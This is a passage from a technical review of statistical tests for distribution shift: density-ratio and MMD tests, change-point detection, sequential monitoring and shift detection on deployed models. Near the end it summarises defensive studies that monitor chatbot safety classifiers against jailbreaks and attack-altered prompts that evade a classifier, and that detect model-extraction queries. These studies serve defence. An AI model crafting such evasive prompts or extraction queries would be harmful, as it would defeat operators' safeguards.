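Here h is the logarithm of the ratio, so the estimated ratio, exp(h), can never be negative. KALE most closely resembles the log-linear version of KLIEP, but KLIEP requires the ratio to average exactly 1 over the reference data, whereas KALE subtracts that average in the objective. The penalty on h keeps the estimated log ratio at a new point from falling without limit, as it can in KLIEP, where one such point could dominate the statistic. A reference point with a very large h could still dominate KALE's statistic, because the formula takes the exponential of h. Like KLIEP, KALE needs an iterative optimisation for every fit.

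### Smooth waves and narrow spikes

The paper's two main benchmarks test opposite kinds of difference between P and Q. In the first, Q is uniform in one or two dimensions and P adds smooth waves of varying height. With 500 points per sample, plain MMD was the best test, as its theory predicts. DrMMD was close behind in one dimension, and KALE lost a lot of power in two. f-Agg, which combines all the divergence tests using MMDAgg's method, came second to MMD.

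The second benchmark comes from particle physics. The reference data follow an exponential distribution, and the new data add a spike at x = 4 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At its largest, the spike contains about 5% of the new points, and the true density ratio peaks at about 105. A new sample of 1,000 points then has about 48 in the spike, while the reference sample typically has at most one point within 0.02 of the spike's centre.

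On this benchmark, DrMMD was the best single test at every spike size, with power reaching 0.96. MMD had little power against small spikes. KALE did well on small spikes but stopped improving once they held about 2% of the points. The paper reasonably attributes this to KALE's use of the logarithm of the density ratio. Between that spike size and the largest, the peak ratio rises by a factor of 2.4, from 44 to 105, but its logarithm rises by only about a quarter.

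MMD may have been at a disadvantage here. The five bandwidths were spaced evenly over a range that depends on the distances between points, which for these data runs from about 0.03 to about 6. If the MMD test used the same five, only the smallest was near the width of the spike, and the next was about 1.5.

Another comparison in the paper's supplement complicates the ranking. It used 5,000 points per sample, a significance level of 2.3% and five other spikes. The peak ratios in the table follow from the stated densities.

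| Spike centre; standard deviation | Share of new points | Peak ratio | Power of DrMMD | Power of KALE | Power of MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6; 0.16 | 4.3% | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 4.0; 0.01 | 0.3% | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 4.0; 0.16 | 0.9% | 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 4.0; 0.64 | 0.6% | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 6.4; 0.16 | 0.5% | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

KALE beat DrMMD in all five cases, but MMD won the first by a wide margin. Ribero and colleagues suggest that MMD does better there because the density ratio is large, but the ratio peaks at only 1.5. The spike contains many points, but they lie where the reference data are already dense, so the difference is broad and shallow, and the sum of a² should detect it well. In the other four cases, under 1% of the points had moved, and MMD's power was barely above its false positive rate.

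No fixed λ would have worked for all of these. On the original spike at x = 4, with only the bandwidths combined, the best λ was 1 for a small spike and about 0.001 for the largest. A weak signal needs strong smoothing to be detectable, while a strong one can be detected despite the extra noise of a small λ. That explains why f-Agg, which covers many divergences and many values of λ at once, did well on both benchmarks. Covering them all loses only a little power.

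The drawback of fitting a density ratio is the computation it requires. Fitting the ratio on 500 points takes roughly 125 million operations per setting, so 30 settings take nearly 4 billion for every shuffle, whereas MMDAgg with 20 kernels takes about 20 million per shuffle for two samples of 500.

### When a small difference is acceptable

The hockey-stick divergence, with f(t) = max(t − c, 0), measures whether two distributions differ by more than an allowed amount, because it is zero if the density ratio never exceeds c. This suits differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. The divergence did poorly in the spike experiment, and the paper advises against it for general testing, but it was good at finding faulty privacy software. With 500 outputs per sample, it caught two broken methods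 of releasing an average 97% and 100% of the time, compared with 77% and 7% for an existing auditing tool.

The paper's last experiment applies the tests to machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. A common standard is that the result should have the same distribution as a model retrained without those examples. The experiment compared several unlearning methods with retraining on image classifiers. MMD, DrMMD and the hockey-stick test rejected every method each time. They also rejected models that were properly retrained but with a different batch size or half as many steps, so a rejection does not by itself show that unlearning failed.

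Ribero and colleagues therefore switched to a three-sample test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the original model or to the retrained one. Both kinds of retrained model passed every time, but three of the four unlearning methods failed.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare KLIEP, uLSIF or RuLSIF with MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE. The closest is in *Collaborative non-parametric two-sample testing*, where de la Concha, Vayatis and Kalogeratos (2024) compared the three ratio methods with older MMD tests. They ran 100 tests at a time, one for each location in a network where only some locations had changed. Each ratio method tested both directions, each at half the significance level, and so avoided LSTT's excess false positives.

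The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of changed locations found against the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed. A perfect test scores 1. Each cell gives the scores for samples of 50, 100 and 250 points.

| What changes | RuLSIF (α = 0.1) | LSTT (plain uLSIF) | KLIEP | MMD, median bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or shape, one dimension | 0.18 / 0.47 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.38 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.34 / 0.55 | 0.33 / 0.50 / 0.54 |
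| Mean or correlation, two dimensions | 0.44 / 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.36 / 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.33 / 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.48 / 0.52 / 0.96 |
| Correlation, three dimensions | 0.01 / 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.23 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.29 / 0.67 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.43 |
| One cluster to five, two dimensions | 0.01 / 0.06 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.05 / 0.60 |

With 50 points, MMD had the best average score, at 0.20 against 0.16 for RuLSIF. RuLSIF did best with 100 points, at 0.43 against 0.27 for MMD, and with 250 points, at 0.74 against 0.63. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a ratio has to be estimated in many directions and most of those estimates are noisy when the sample is small. But the scores are erratic, and LSTT's score in the first row fell from 0.38 to 0.23 when the sample grew from 100 points to 250, which suggests unstable tuning.

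An MMD test tuned for power did no better than one using the median bandwidth. The paper's proposed method beat all the others. It fits relative density ratios jointly so that neighbouring locations get similar estimates, but it needs many related tests that can share information.

These results favour RuLSIF over an MMD test from 2012, but they do not show how it would compare with the aggregated tests. The comparison of DrMMD and MMD in the f-divergence paper is more informative on that point, because DrMMD is a modern relative of uLSIF and the tests there combine many settings. In that comparison, which test did better depended on the shape of the difference between the distributions.

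## Testing a data stream again and again, 2012 to 2026

The tests described so far compare two finished samples once. A monitor compares new data with old every hour or minute, and nobody knows when a shift will come. Power alone is not enough to judge a monitoring method, so researchers also measure the detection delay, the number of observations between the shift and the alarm.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish abrupt shifts from incremental ones, where the distribution changes smoothly, and gradual ones, where old and new data mix for a while. Old distributions can also return, for example with the seasons.

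### Comparing two adjacent windows

In *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation*, Liu, Yamada, Collier and Sugiyama slid two neighbouring windows along a series and used density ratios to compare them:

1. Stack every 10 consecutive observations into one vector, a subsequence. A change of rhythm then changes the distribution of the subsequences, even if single values stay as they were.
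2. Take 50 consecutive subsequences as one sample and the next 50 as the other.
3. Fit the density ratio and compute a divergence: KL for KLIEP, Pearson for uLSIF, and relative Pearson with α = 0.1 for RuLSIF.
4. Exchange the samples, repeat step 3, and add the two divergences to get the score.
5. Move one observation forward and start again. Peaks in the score that exceed a threshold are alarms.

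Adding both directions was necessary because, in a test series whose standard deviation fell from 2 to 1 and later returned to 2, one direction detected only the fall and the other only the return.

The score for a given moment needs 59 observations from after that moment, which is why the method is called retrospective. Comparing adjacent windows is also a poor way to detect slow drift. If the mean moves by half a unit over 5,000 observations, the means of two adjacent 50-observation windows differ by only 0.005. Comparing new data with a fixed reference sample would eventually reveal that drift.

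The table shows the average area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect. The artificial series had 5,000 observations with a change every 100. The activity data came from accelerometers. The speech data were noisy recordings, and the task was to find where a voice started and stopped.

| Series | KLIEP | uLSIF | RuLSIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in the mean | 0.713 | 0.763 | 0.848 |
| Changes in variance | 0.623 | 0.806 | 0.846 |
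| Changes in correlation | 0.904 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Changes in frequency | 0.602 | 0.801 | 0.844 |
| Human activity | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.977 |
| Speech in noise | 0.638 | 0.863 | 0.940 |

RuLSIF had the highest average score in every row of the results table, and on the artificial data the methods ranked in the same order for windows of 25, 50 and 75 subsequences. On the activity data, a method that tracks the series' underlying linear dynamics scored 0.944, better than KLIEP and uLSIF.

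### Trees and neural networks

In *Generalization of Change-Point Detection in Time Series Data*, Hushchyn and Ustyuzhanin (2020) replaced the sum of kernels in the density-ratio model with boosted decision trees or a small neural network. They trained some models on RuLSIF's squared-error criterion and others as classifiers, whose predicted odds give the ratio. Each window held 500 subsequences (200 for the Kepler data), half for training and half for computing the score.

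| Series | Kernel RuLSIF | Trees, RuLSIF criterion | Network, RuLSIF criterion | Trees, classifier | Network, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, plus a noise channel | 0.867 | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
| Variance, plus a noise channel | 0.760 | 0.892 | 0.833 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| Frequency | 0.843 | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| Starlight (Kepler telescope) | 0.844 | 0.940 | 0.825 | 0.950 | 0.943 |
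| Earthquake recordings | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.971 |

Trees beat the kernel model in every comparison. A Gaussian kernel measures distance over all channels, so a channel of pure noise blurs the comparison, whereas trees can learn to ignore it. The kernel baseline was weak, though, because it used only 10 kernels, while the 2012 method used one for each of the 50 subsequences. The larger windows also delay detection, because the score peaks about 500 observations after the change.

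### A score is not a test

These methods rank moments by how much the data changed, but they don't establish how high a score must be to count as evidence of a change. Liu, Yamada, Collier and Sugiyama wrote that they left out hypothesis testing because computing p-values often takes too long. Their "false positive rate" is the share of alarms that are wrong. On a stream that never changes, every alarm is wrong, so this rate is 100% whether there is one alarm or a thousand. An operator therefore can't use a high AUC to determine how often an unchanging stream will raise an alarm.

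AUC figures from different papers are also hard to compare. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) compared an MMD statistic with the relative density-ratio method on more recordings from the same two collections. The MMD statistic had an AUC of 0.80 on speech, against 0.76 for the ratio method, and 0.89 on activity, against 0.72. On the street recordings with a clear voice, from which the 2012 speech examples came, the ratio method scored 0.43, compared with its earlier average of 0.94. The two papers used different recordings, tuning and scoring rules, and any of these could explain the gap.

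### The arithmetic of repeated testing

Suppose a monitor runs a valid test at the 5% level every hour, each time on fresh, independent data. If the distribution doesn't change, the monitor raises 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day on average, and at least one on about 71% of days (1 − 0.95²⁴). If a real shift happens once a month, the operator sees about 36 false alarms for each one.

Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test, applied repeatedly to an unbounded stream, eventually raises a false alarm. In experiments for *Who Drifted* (2026), a z-test on a rolling window raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams without drift in one data set and 67% in another. A test built for repeated use did so on about 3%.

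Monitors often test overlapping data, which makes the number of false alarms harder to interpret. Testing the latest hour of data every minute at the 5% level produces an average of 72 false alarms from 1,440 tests a day, but they come in bursts because successive tests share nearly all their data. Tests that reuse a fixed reference sample are also dependent, because an unrepresentative sample makes all of them more likely to reject.

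### Why shuffling fails on a stream

Overlap between successive tests leaves each single permutation test valid. Dependence within a sample does not, because the data are then no longer exchangeable.

Stacked subsequences have this problem even when the original observations are independent. Neighbouring subsequences share nine of their ten values, and 50 of them cover only 59 observations, which is enough for only five subsequences that don't overlap. Shuffling treats all 50 as independent.

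Autocorrelation, the correlation between observations close together in time, has the same effect. Suppose each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. The variance of a window's average is then about three times what it would be for independent data. Shuffling removes the correlation, so the permutation threshold is based on the smaller variance. For two windows of 50 observations, a permutation test on averages at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 25% of the time. Larger windows don't help, because the variance is still about three times that of independent data.

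*Randomization Inference* (2024) describes the same mismatch of variances in permutation tests for autocorrelation, and *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) calls the resulting error rate "shockingly different from the nominal level". In that setting, dividing the statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for the dependence makes the test valid in large samples.

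### Shuffling blocks

An analyst can instead shuffle blocks of consecutive observations, which keeps the dependence inside each block. The blocks must be long enough that one block carries little information about the next, and even then the test is only approximately valid.

Longer blocks leave fewer ways to shuffle the data. Two samples of 50 observations each, shuffled in blocks of 10, can be split in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. Blocks of 25 allow only six splits, so the smallest p-value is 33% and the test can never reject at the 5% level.

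Other methods keep more of the data's order. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes time-shifting, which slides one series against another, as a permutation test restricted to circular shifts. This test checks whether two series are related, not whether their distributions differ. For MMD, *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) uses random observation weights that are correlated over time. Its guarantee holds in large samples when the two series are independent of each other and each one's dependence on its own past fades quickly.

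None of these methods recovers the information lost to dependence. With the correlation above and 50 observations per window, a z-test with a correct threshold detects the running example's half-unit shift with a probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.71 for independent observations. It needs 150 observations per window to reach 0.71, which triples the wait.

### Stricter thresholds

The simplest protection against false alarms from repeated testing is a Bonferroni correction. With 24 tests a day, each runs at the 0.21% level (5%/24), and a permutation test then needs at least 479 shuffles. In the running example, with 50 fresh points per sample every hour, the z-test's power falls from 0.71 to 0.28, and the average wait for an alarm rises from 1.4 tests to about 3.5. Restoring the power of a single test to 0.71 at the corrected level takes about 105 points per sample.

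Testing each day's data at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm on that day to 5%. Over a year without any shift, the monitor still raises a false alarm on about 18 days on average. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the total number of tests, which is unknown when monitoring has no planned end.

### Controlling the time between false alarms

Engineers often accept that false alarms will happen and control how far apart they are. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed.

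Li and colleagues use this measure for MMD. They compare the latest block of observations with several reference blocks, average the MMD² estimates, and divide by the standard deviation of that average when nothing has changed. Their formula links the threshold to the average run length and accounts for the overlap between successive blocks, so a user can set the threshold without shuffling data or running simulations. For blocks of 20, it gives a threshold of about 3.4 for an average run length of 5,000 and about 4.0 for 50,000. The formula tends to set the threshold too low for small blocks, and they add a correction for skewness.

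At a run length of 5,000, they compared the average delay with that of Hotelling's T², which uses the sample mean and covariance.

| Change | Delay, MMD | Delay, Hotelling's T² |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 means shift by about 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Variance doubles in 5 of 20 dimensions | 9.1 | 25.5 |
| Variance doubles in all 20 dimensions | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Normal to a mixture of two normals | 23.4 | not detected |
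| Normal to Laplace, one dimension | 23.0 | not detected |

These figures probably understate the true delays. A single new observation in a block of 20 can hardly reveal a doubled variance, so the count seems to start once the block is full of new data. For the difficult changes, the averages also exclude every run in which MMD took more than 50 steps.

A density ratio can serve the same purpose without windows. The classical CUSUM procedure adds up log r(x) over the observations, resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. In the running example, each observation lowers the sum by 0.125 on average before the shift and raises it by 0.125 afterwards. A threshold of log 5,000, or 8.5, guarantees an average run length of at least 5,000 observations between false alarms, and detects the shift after roughly 8.5/0.125 = 68 observations. Multiplying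 the guaranteed run length by ten adds only about 18 observations to the detection delay.

That calculation assumes the ratio is known. In *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019), a network learns the ratio from 500 or 2,500 examples of each distribution, but a monitor rarely has examples of the shifted data in advance. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) builds the running sum from MMD instead and doesn't need an exact model of either distribution.

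### Tests that are valid at every moment

A stronger guarantee caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, get it from an imaginary gambler who bets that P and Q differ:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each new pair, one point x from the new data and one point y from the reference stream, use the earlier pairs to choose a function g, an estimate of the witness function, and a stake between −1 and 1.
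3. Observe the pair and multiply the wealth by 1 + stake × (g(x) − g(y)).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise return to step 2.

If P and Q are the same, x and y are interchangeable, so g(x) − g(y) averages zero and no strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. Setting this threshold doesn't require shuffling the data. The method also works when the distributions change over time, as long as both streams change together.

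The faster the wealth grows, the sooner the test raises an alarm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) calls the average growth of log-wealth the e-power. In the running example at bandwidth 1, a gambler who knew the true witness function and the best stake would gain about 0.05 in log-wealth per pair and reach log 20 = 3.0 after about 60 pairs. A real gambler has to learn both, which takes longer. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the average wait grows roughly like 1/MMD², so the test detects large shifts early, without a sample size fixed in advance.

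Late shifts are harder to detect because every bet tends to lose money while nothing changes, and the gambler has to win it back after the shift. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) address this by splitting the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times and lose nothing until then. Detecting a shift after 4,000 quiet observations then takes a gain of about log 4,000 = 8.3 in log wealth on top of the usual 3.0, nearly four times as much evidence as a shift at the start. They prove that no method with this guarantee can avoid a delay that grows with the logarithm of the shift time. In their experiments, the new method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier betting methods after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations.

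Their monitor ranks one number per input, such as a classifier's confidence, against a fixed reference sample, so it can only detect shifts that change that number. Its 5% cap holds if the reference sample is representative, and the user has to allow separately for the chance that it isn't. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) removes the need for this allowance by calculating the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ones. Both methods keep new data out of the reference sample, because adding data from after a shift would gradually make the shift look normal.

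### The work per update

Updating MMD takes little computation. When an observation arrives, Li and colleagues drop the oldest point from each block and compute kernel values only for the new points. With five reference blocks of 50 points, each update requires about 800 kernel values.

A ratio method has to refit for every new observation. With the 2012 settings, choosing among 25 combinations of bandwidth and penalty by five-fold cross-validation in both directions means solving 250 systems of 50 equations each time, which takes about 10 million multiplications. Fixing the bandwidth and penalty in advance reduces this to two systems, but the settings are then no longer tuned to the data. *Online Neural Networks for Change-Point Detection* (2020) updates a network as data arrive instead of refitting it. *Noise-contrastive Online Change Point Detection* (2022) updates a classifier in a similar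 way and proves bounds on the run length and the delay.

The betting test needs more computation for each new pair as it runs, because its function g is a sum over all earlier points. The 10,000th pair requires about 40,000 kernel values, and the whole run up to that point requires about 200 million, as many as one ordinary MMD² estimate on 10,000 points per sample.

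## Shift tests on deployed models, 2018 to 2026

Monitors for deployed models usually reduce inputs such as photographs, prompts or tables with many columns to something smaller before testing them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton made an early broad comparison of such monitors in *Failing Loudly*, a 2018 preprint published in 2019. They used small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and objects (CIFAR-10), and altered the new sample in ten ways, including noise, rotations, adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of one class. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

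Rabanser and colleagues reduced the dimension of each image in several ways, such as by random projection or by taking the output probabilities of a trained image classifier. They then ran MMD or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two samples' cumulative distributions of a single variable. They applied KS to each feature separately, with a Bonferroni correction. KS on the classifier's output probabilities worked best.

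In October 2026, Pullu and colleagues reran three of the other combinations: KS on raw pixels, KS on random projections, and MMD. They ran MMD only up to 1,000 images. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, although the rate for KS on projections was 14 points lower than published at two sample sizes. The table shows the smallest sample at which the median p-value fell below 0.05.

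| Shift | Images affected | KS on pixels | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Gaussian noise | 50% | 200 | not by 1,000 |
| Gaussian noise | 10% | 10,000 | not by 1,000 |
| Rotation, translation or zoom | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| Rotation, translation or zoom | 10% | not by 10,000 | not by 1,000 |
| One class removed | 100% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Transformation and class removal together | 10% | 50 | 50 |

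Noise changes the distribution of every pixel, so tests that check each pixel separately can detect it with few images. Removing a class changes the mix of images more than any single pixel, and MMD needed far fewer images than those tests to detect it. Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, neither KS test detected any of them, and MMD detected 7%.

### From 10,000 images to 137 million rows

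Pullu and colleagues then tested the table behind Trendyol's recommendations, which has 137.5 million rows. Of its 158 single-number columns, 148 were 0 in every row. The researchers kept the other ten and added their artificial label. Partway through the table, they changed only the rule that produced the label. They used MMD with random Fourier features to compare 50 consecutive batches of about 2.75 million rows each with a fixed reference of 100,000 rows.

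In the strong version of the change, about 26% of the labels in a fully shifted batch flipped. The test detected 80% of the shifted batches and raised an alarm on 3.2% of the others. In the weak version, about 1.4% of the labels flipped, and the test detected none of the shifted batches.

The weak change raised the share of positive labels from 22.0% to 22.5%, a difference of more than four standard errors if the rows are independent, so a simpler test would probably have detected it. MMD combined that column with ten unchanged ones, and its threshold was high. Pullu and colleagues had set the threshold from 29 unshifted batches. In one of these, product collections were naturally 19% larger than in the reference, and MMD² was about 20 times its usual value. That batch probably accounts for all the false alarms, though strictly speaking its data had changed.

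KS tests on single columns flagged every batch, shifted or not. Two identifier columns had a KS gap of about 0.20 between the reference rows and every batch, whereas the changed label produced a gap of only 0.06. The exact MMD test, run on 3,000 rows at a time, flagged 98% of the unshifted batches. The same code had reproduced the image results, so the problem was probably the choice of rows and columns.

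### Raw inputs, embeddings or outputs

A monitor can test the raw inputs, the model's outputs, or the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network computes before its output. Features that haven't shifted add noise to the test, as in the earlier example with 1,000 features. Testing the embeddings or outputs avoids this noise if the network has learned to ignore those features.

Testing outputs takes little compute, but the result depends on which model produced them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored four classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a chatbot is harmful. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's rules). A KS test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed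 reference.

All 800 runs ended in an alarm, but 106 did not count as detections because the alarm came before the shift or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream without a shift, so the detection rate was 86.8%. When the new prompts were in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, the KS test needed an average of 32 prompts to detect the shift with scores from a small fine-tuned classifier (DeBERTa), and 94 with scores from Meta's Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts.

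Leong also ran MMD on the classifiers' embeddings for three kinds of shift. MMD detected all 120 shifted streams at the first window tested, with false alarm rates between 0% and 10% depending on the classifier. Leong started MMD only once the window contained only shifted prompts, so its delays can't be compared with those of KS. The task was also easy, since most of the new prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless. In a simulation with a weaker signal, about 20% of the traffic had to be shifted for KS to detect the change 80% of the time.

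A shift in the inputs can also barely show in a model's outputs. Leong tested 22 prompts that an automated attack had altered so that DeBERTa scored them as safe. KS on DeBERTa's scores detected the shift in 2 of 40 runs, because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. The same alterations pushed Llama Guard's scores towards "harmful", and KS on those scores detected the shift in 14 of 40 runs.

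### Detecting attempts to copy a language model

An attacker can copy a hosted language model by training another model on its answers to many queries. These queries look ordinary individually but differ from normal traffic as a set. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) embed queries in batches of 1,500 and average the MMD² between each batch and 20 batches of benign queries. They flag a batch if this average exceeds the 95th percentile of MMD² between pairs of benign batches.

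On 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic, the detector found every batch in which at least 25% of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of batches with 10%, and 59.0% with 5%. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of benign batches, far below the nominal 5%, probably because the score averages 20 comparisons while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. A threshold computed from averaged scores should detect more attacks while keeping false alarms near 5%.

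Batch size mattered most. On five of the pairs, the detection rate for a 10% attacker share rose from 4.8% with batches of 100 queries to 93.6% with batches of 1,500. The choice of embedding model mattered when attackers were rare, with detection ranging from 52% to 72% across five models at a 5% share. Averaged over all attacker shares, the choice of statistic mattered more than the choice of embedding. Detection ranged from 90% to 94% across the five models, while six other detection methods using the same embeddings averaged between 49% and 89% and raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of benign batches.

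The detector needs clean reference data. When 5% of the reference queries came from attackers, it flagged 63% of benign batches. It flagged almost no batches with a 5% attacker share, because those now resembled the reference. Because the benign test queries came from the same pool as the reference queries, the 0.3% false alarm rate doesn't measure how often the detector would flag legitimate users who moved on to new topics.

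### Different does not mean worse

The main objection to all these monitors is that they test whether the data are different, whereas an operator wants to know whether the model has become worse. With enough data, a test detects differences that don't matter. Suppose the inputs follow N(0,1) and the model is wrong whenever x is above 1, which gives an error rate of 15.9%. If the mean rises by 0.01, the error rate rises only to 16.1%, but a z-test with a million points per sample detects the shift almost every time.

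Harmless variety in prompts also causes false alarms at ordinary sample sizes. Leong built a stream of harmless prompts from general chat, code, creative writing and long conversations. On this stream, a KS threshold set on more uniform prompts gave false alarms 23.4% of the time, up from 4.3%. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The opposite failure is pure concept shift, where the model gets worse but a test on inputs has nothing to detect.

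A partial remedy is to set a minimum effect size, so that the monitor raises an alarm only if the shift exceeds a tolerated amount. A confidence interval can check this, but an ordinary permutation test can't, because shuffling assumes that P and Q are the same. With a million points per sample, the estimated shift of 0.01 has a margin of error of about 0.003, so an operator who tolerates shifts up to 0.1 gets no alarm. In the running example with 100 points per sample, the interval is typically 0.5 ± 0.28, which is entirely above 0.1, so the monitor raises an alarm. The tolerated amount is still hard to choose, because an MMD of 0.05 doesn't correspond to any particular loss of accuracy. The loss depends on where the model makes its errors.

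Dolin and colleagues propose setting the tolerance directly on performance. In their plan for clinical AI, one test checks whether the data have changed. If they have, another checks whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, and a further step looks for the patients affected. The performance test needs correct labels for new patients. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have any plan for surveillance after deployment.

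### Using disagreement to detect harmful shifts

One way to get closer to performance without labels is to measure how uncertain the model's predictions are. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do this with a method called D3M:

1. Train the model so that its last layer gives a probability distribution over possible outputs, not a single output.
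2. On held-out reference data, draw many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution. Record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. Repeat this on many resampled data sets.
3. Compute the same number for the new data, and raise an alarm if it is above the 90th percentile of the reference values.

Alternative predictions should agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree where they do not. The table gives the percentage of harmful shifts detected at the 10% level with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs. Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models to disagree on the new data.

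| Data | D3M | Detectron | Deep-kernel MMD | Classifier two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38 / 25 / 69 | 24 / 57 / 82 | 9 / 12 / 27 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 40 / 45 / 74 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 24 / 10 / 5 | 3 / 4 / 4 |
| Tissue images, other hospitals | 89 / 93 / 99 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 11 / 59 / 59 |

D3M beat Detectron in only three of the nine comparisons, but it is easier to run because it needs neither the training data nor retraining after deployment. Its results on the heart data were erratic, with a standard deviation of up to 33 points across ten runs. Deep-kernel MMD did poorly partly because samples of 50 are far too small to train a kernel. In its own paper, it had a power of 74% on the CIFAR-10.1 photographs, with 1,031 photographs per sample.

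All three shifts in the table lower accuracy, so they don't test whether D3M ignores harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records. They trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using data from before 2018, and applied it to data from later half-years, when its performance hardly changed. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data, performance fell and all the methods detected the shift.

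D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Some such assumption is unavoidable because D3M computes its statistic from the inputs alone, and the distribution of that statistic doesn't change under pure concept shift.

### Measuring risk with a few labels

Even a few labels remove that limit. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test whether the model's average loss since deployment exceeds its reference loss by more than a tolerance. They combine one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. Another model supplies artificial labels for all of them, and the estimate is

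(average loss on unlabelled data, using artificial labels) + (average on labelled data of true loss − loss using the artificial label).

For example, suppose the artificial labels give an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled data and 14% on the labelled data, where the true rate is 18%. The estimate is 12% + (18% − 14%) = 16%. The second term corrects the bias of the artificial labels, so they can be poor without making the estimate wrong on average. The better they are, the less the estimate varies.

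The method uses these estimates to compute a lower confidence bound on the running loss that holds at every step simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the reference loss plus the tolerance. This limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, without assumptions about how the data shift, but the labelled inputs must be a random sample of what the model receives.

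In an image experiment, noise gradually raised the loss, which passed the tolerance at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only the labelled inputs did so at about step 800, and a method using no labels never did. For a language model answering questions, the loss passed the tolerance at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Alarms came earlier with stronger labelling models, on average at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest.

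The saving over labels alone is modest, and these experiments allowed false alarms in up to 25% of runs, compared with the usual 5%. The running average also delays detection of late failures. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 20%, the average takes another 1,000 steps to exceed a tolerance of 5 points, even if every loss is known exactly.

### What a fitted ratio offers after an alarm

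Once an operator knows that the data have shifted, the density ratio, unlike MMD², shows which inputs have become more common and by what factor, and supplies weights for estimating the model's accuracy on the new data from old labels.

The MMD witness function also locates the shift. It is largest where the surplus of new points is greatest, whereas the density ratio is largest where new points are most over-represented, even if there are hardly any of them. In the running example with bandwidth 1, the witness function falls from 0.150 at x = 1.7 to 0.003 at x = 5, while the ratio rises from 2.1 to 10.8. The witness function is therefore the better starting point for an operator looking for the main cause of an alarm. The ratio is better for finding rare inputs that the reference data barely cover, though it is least reliable there.

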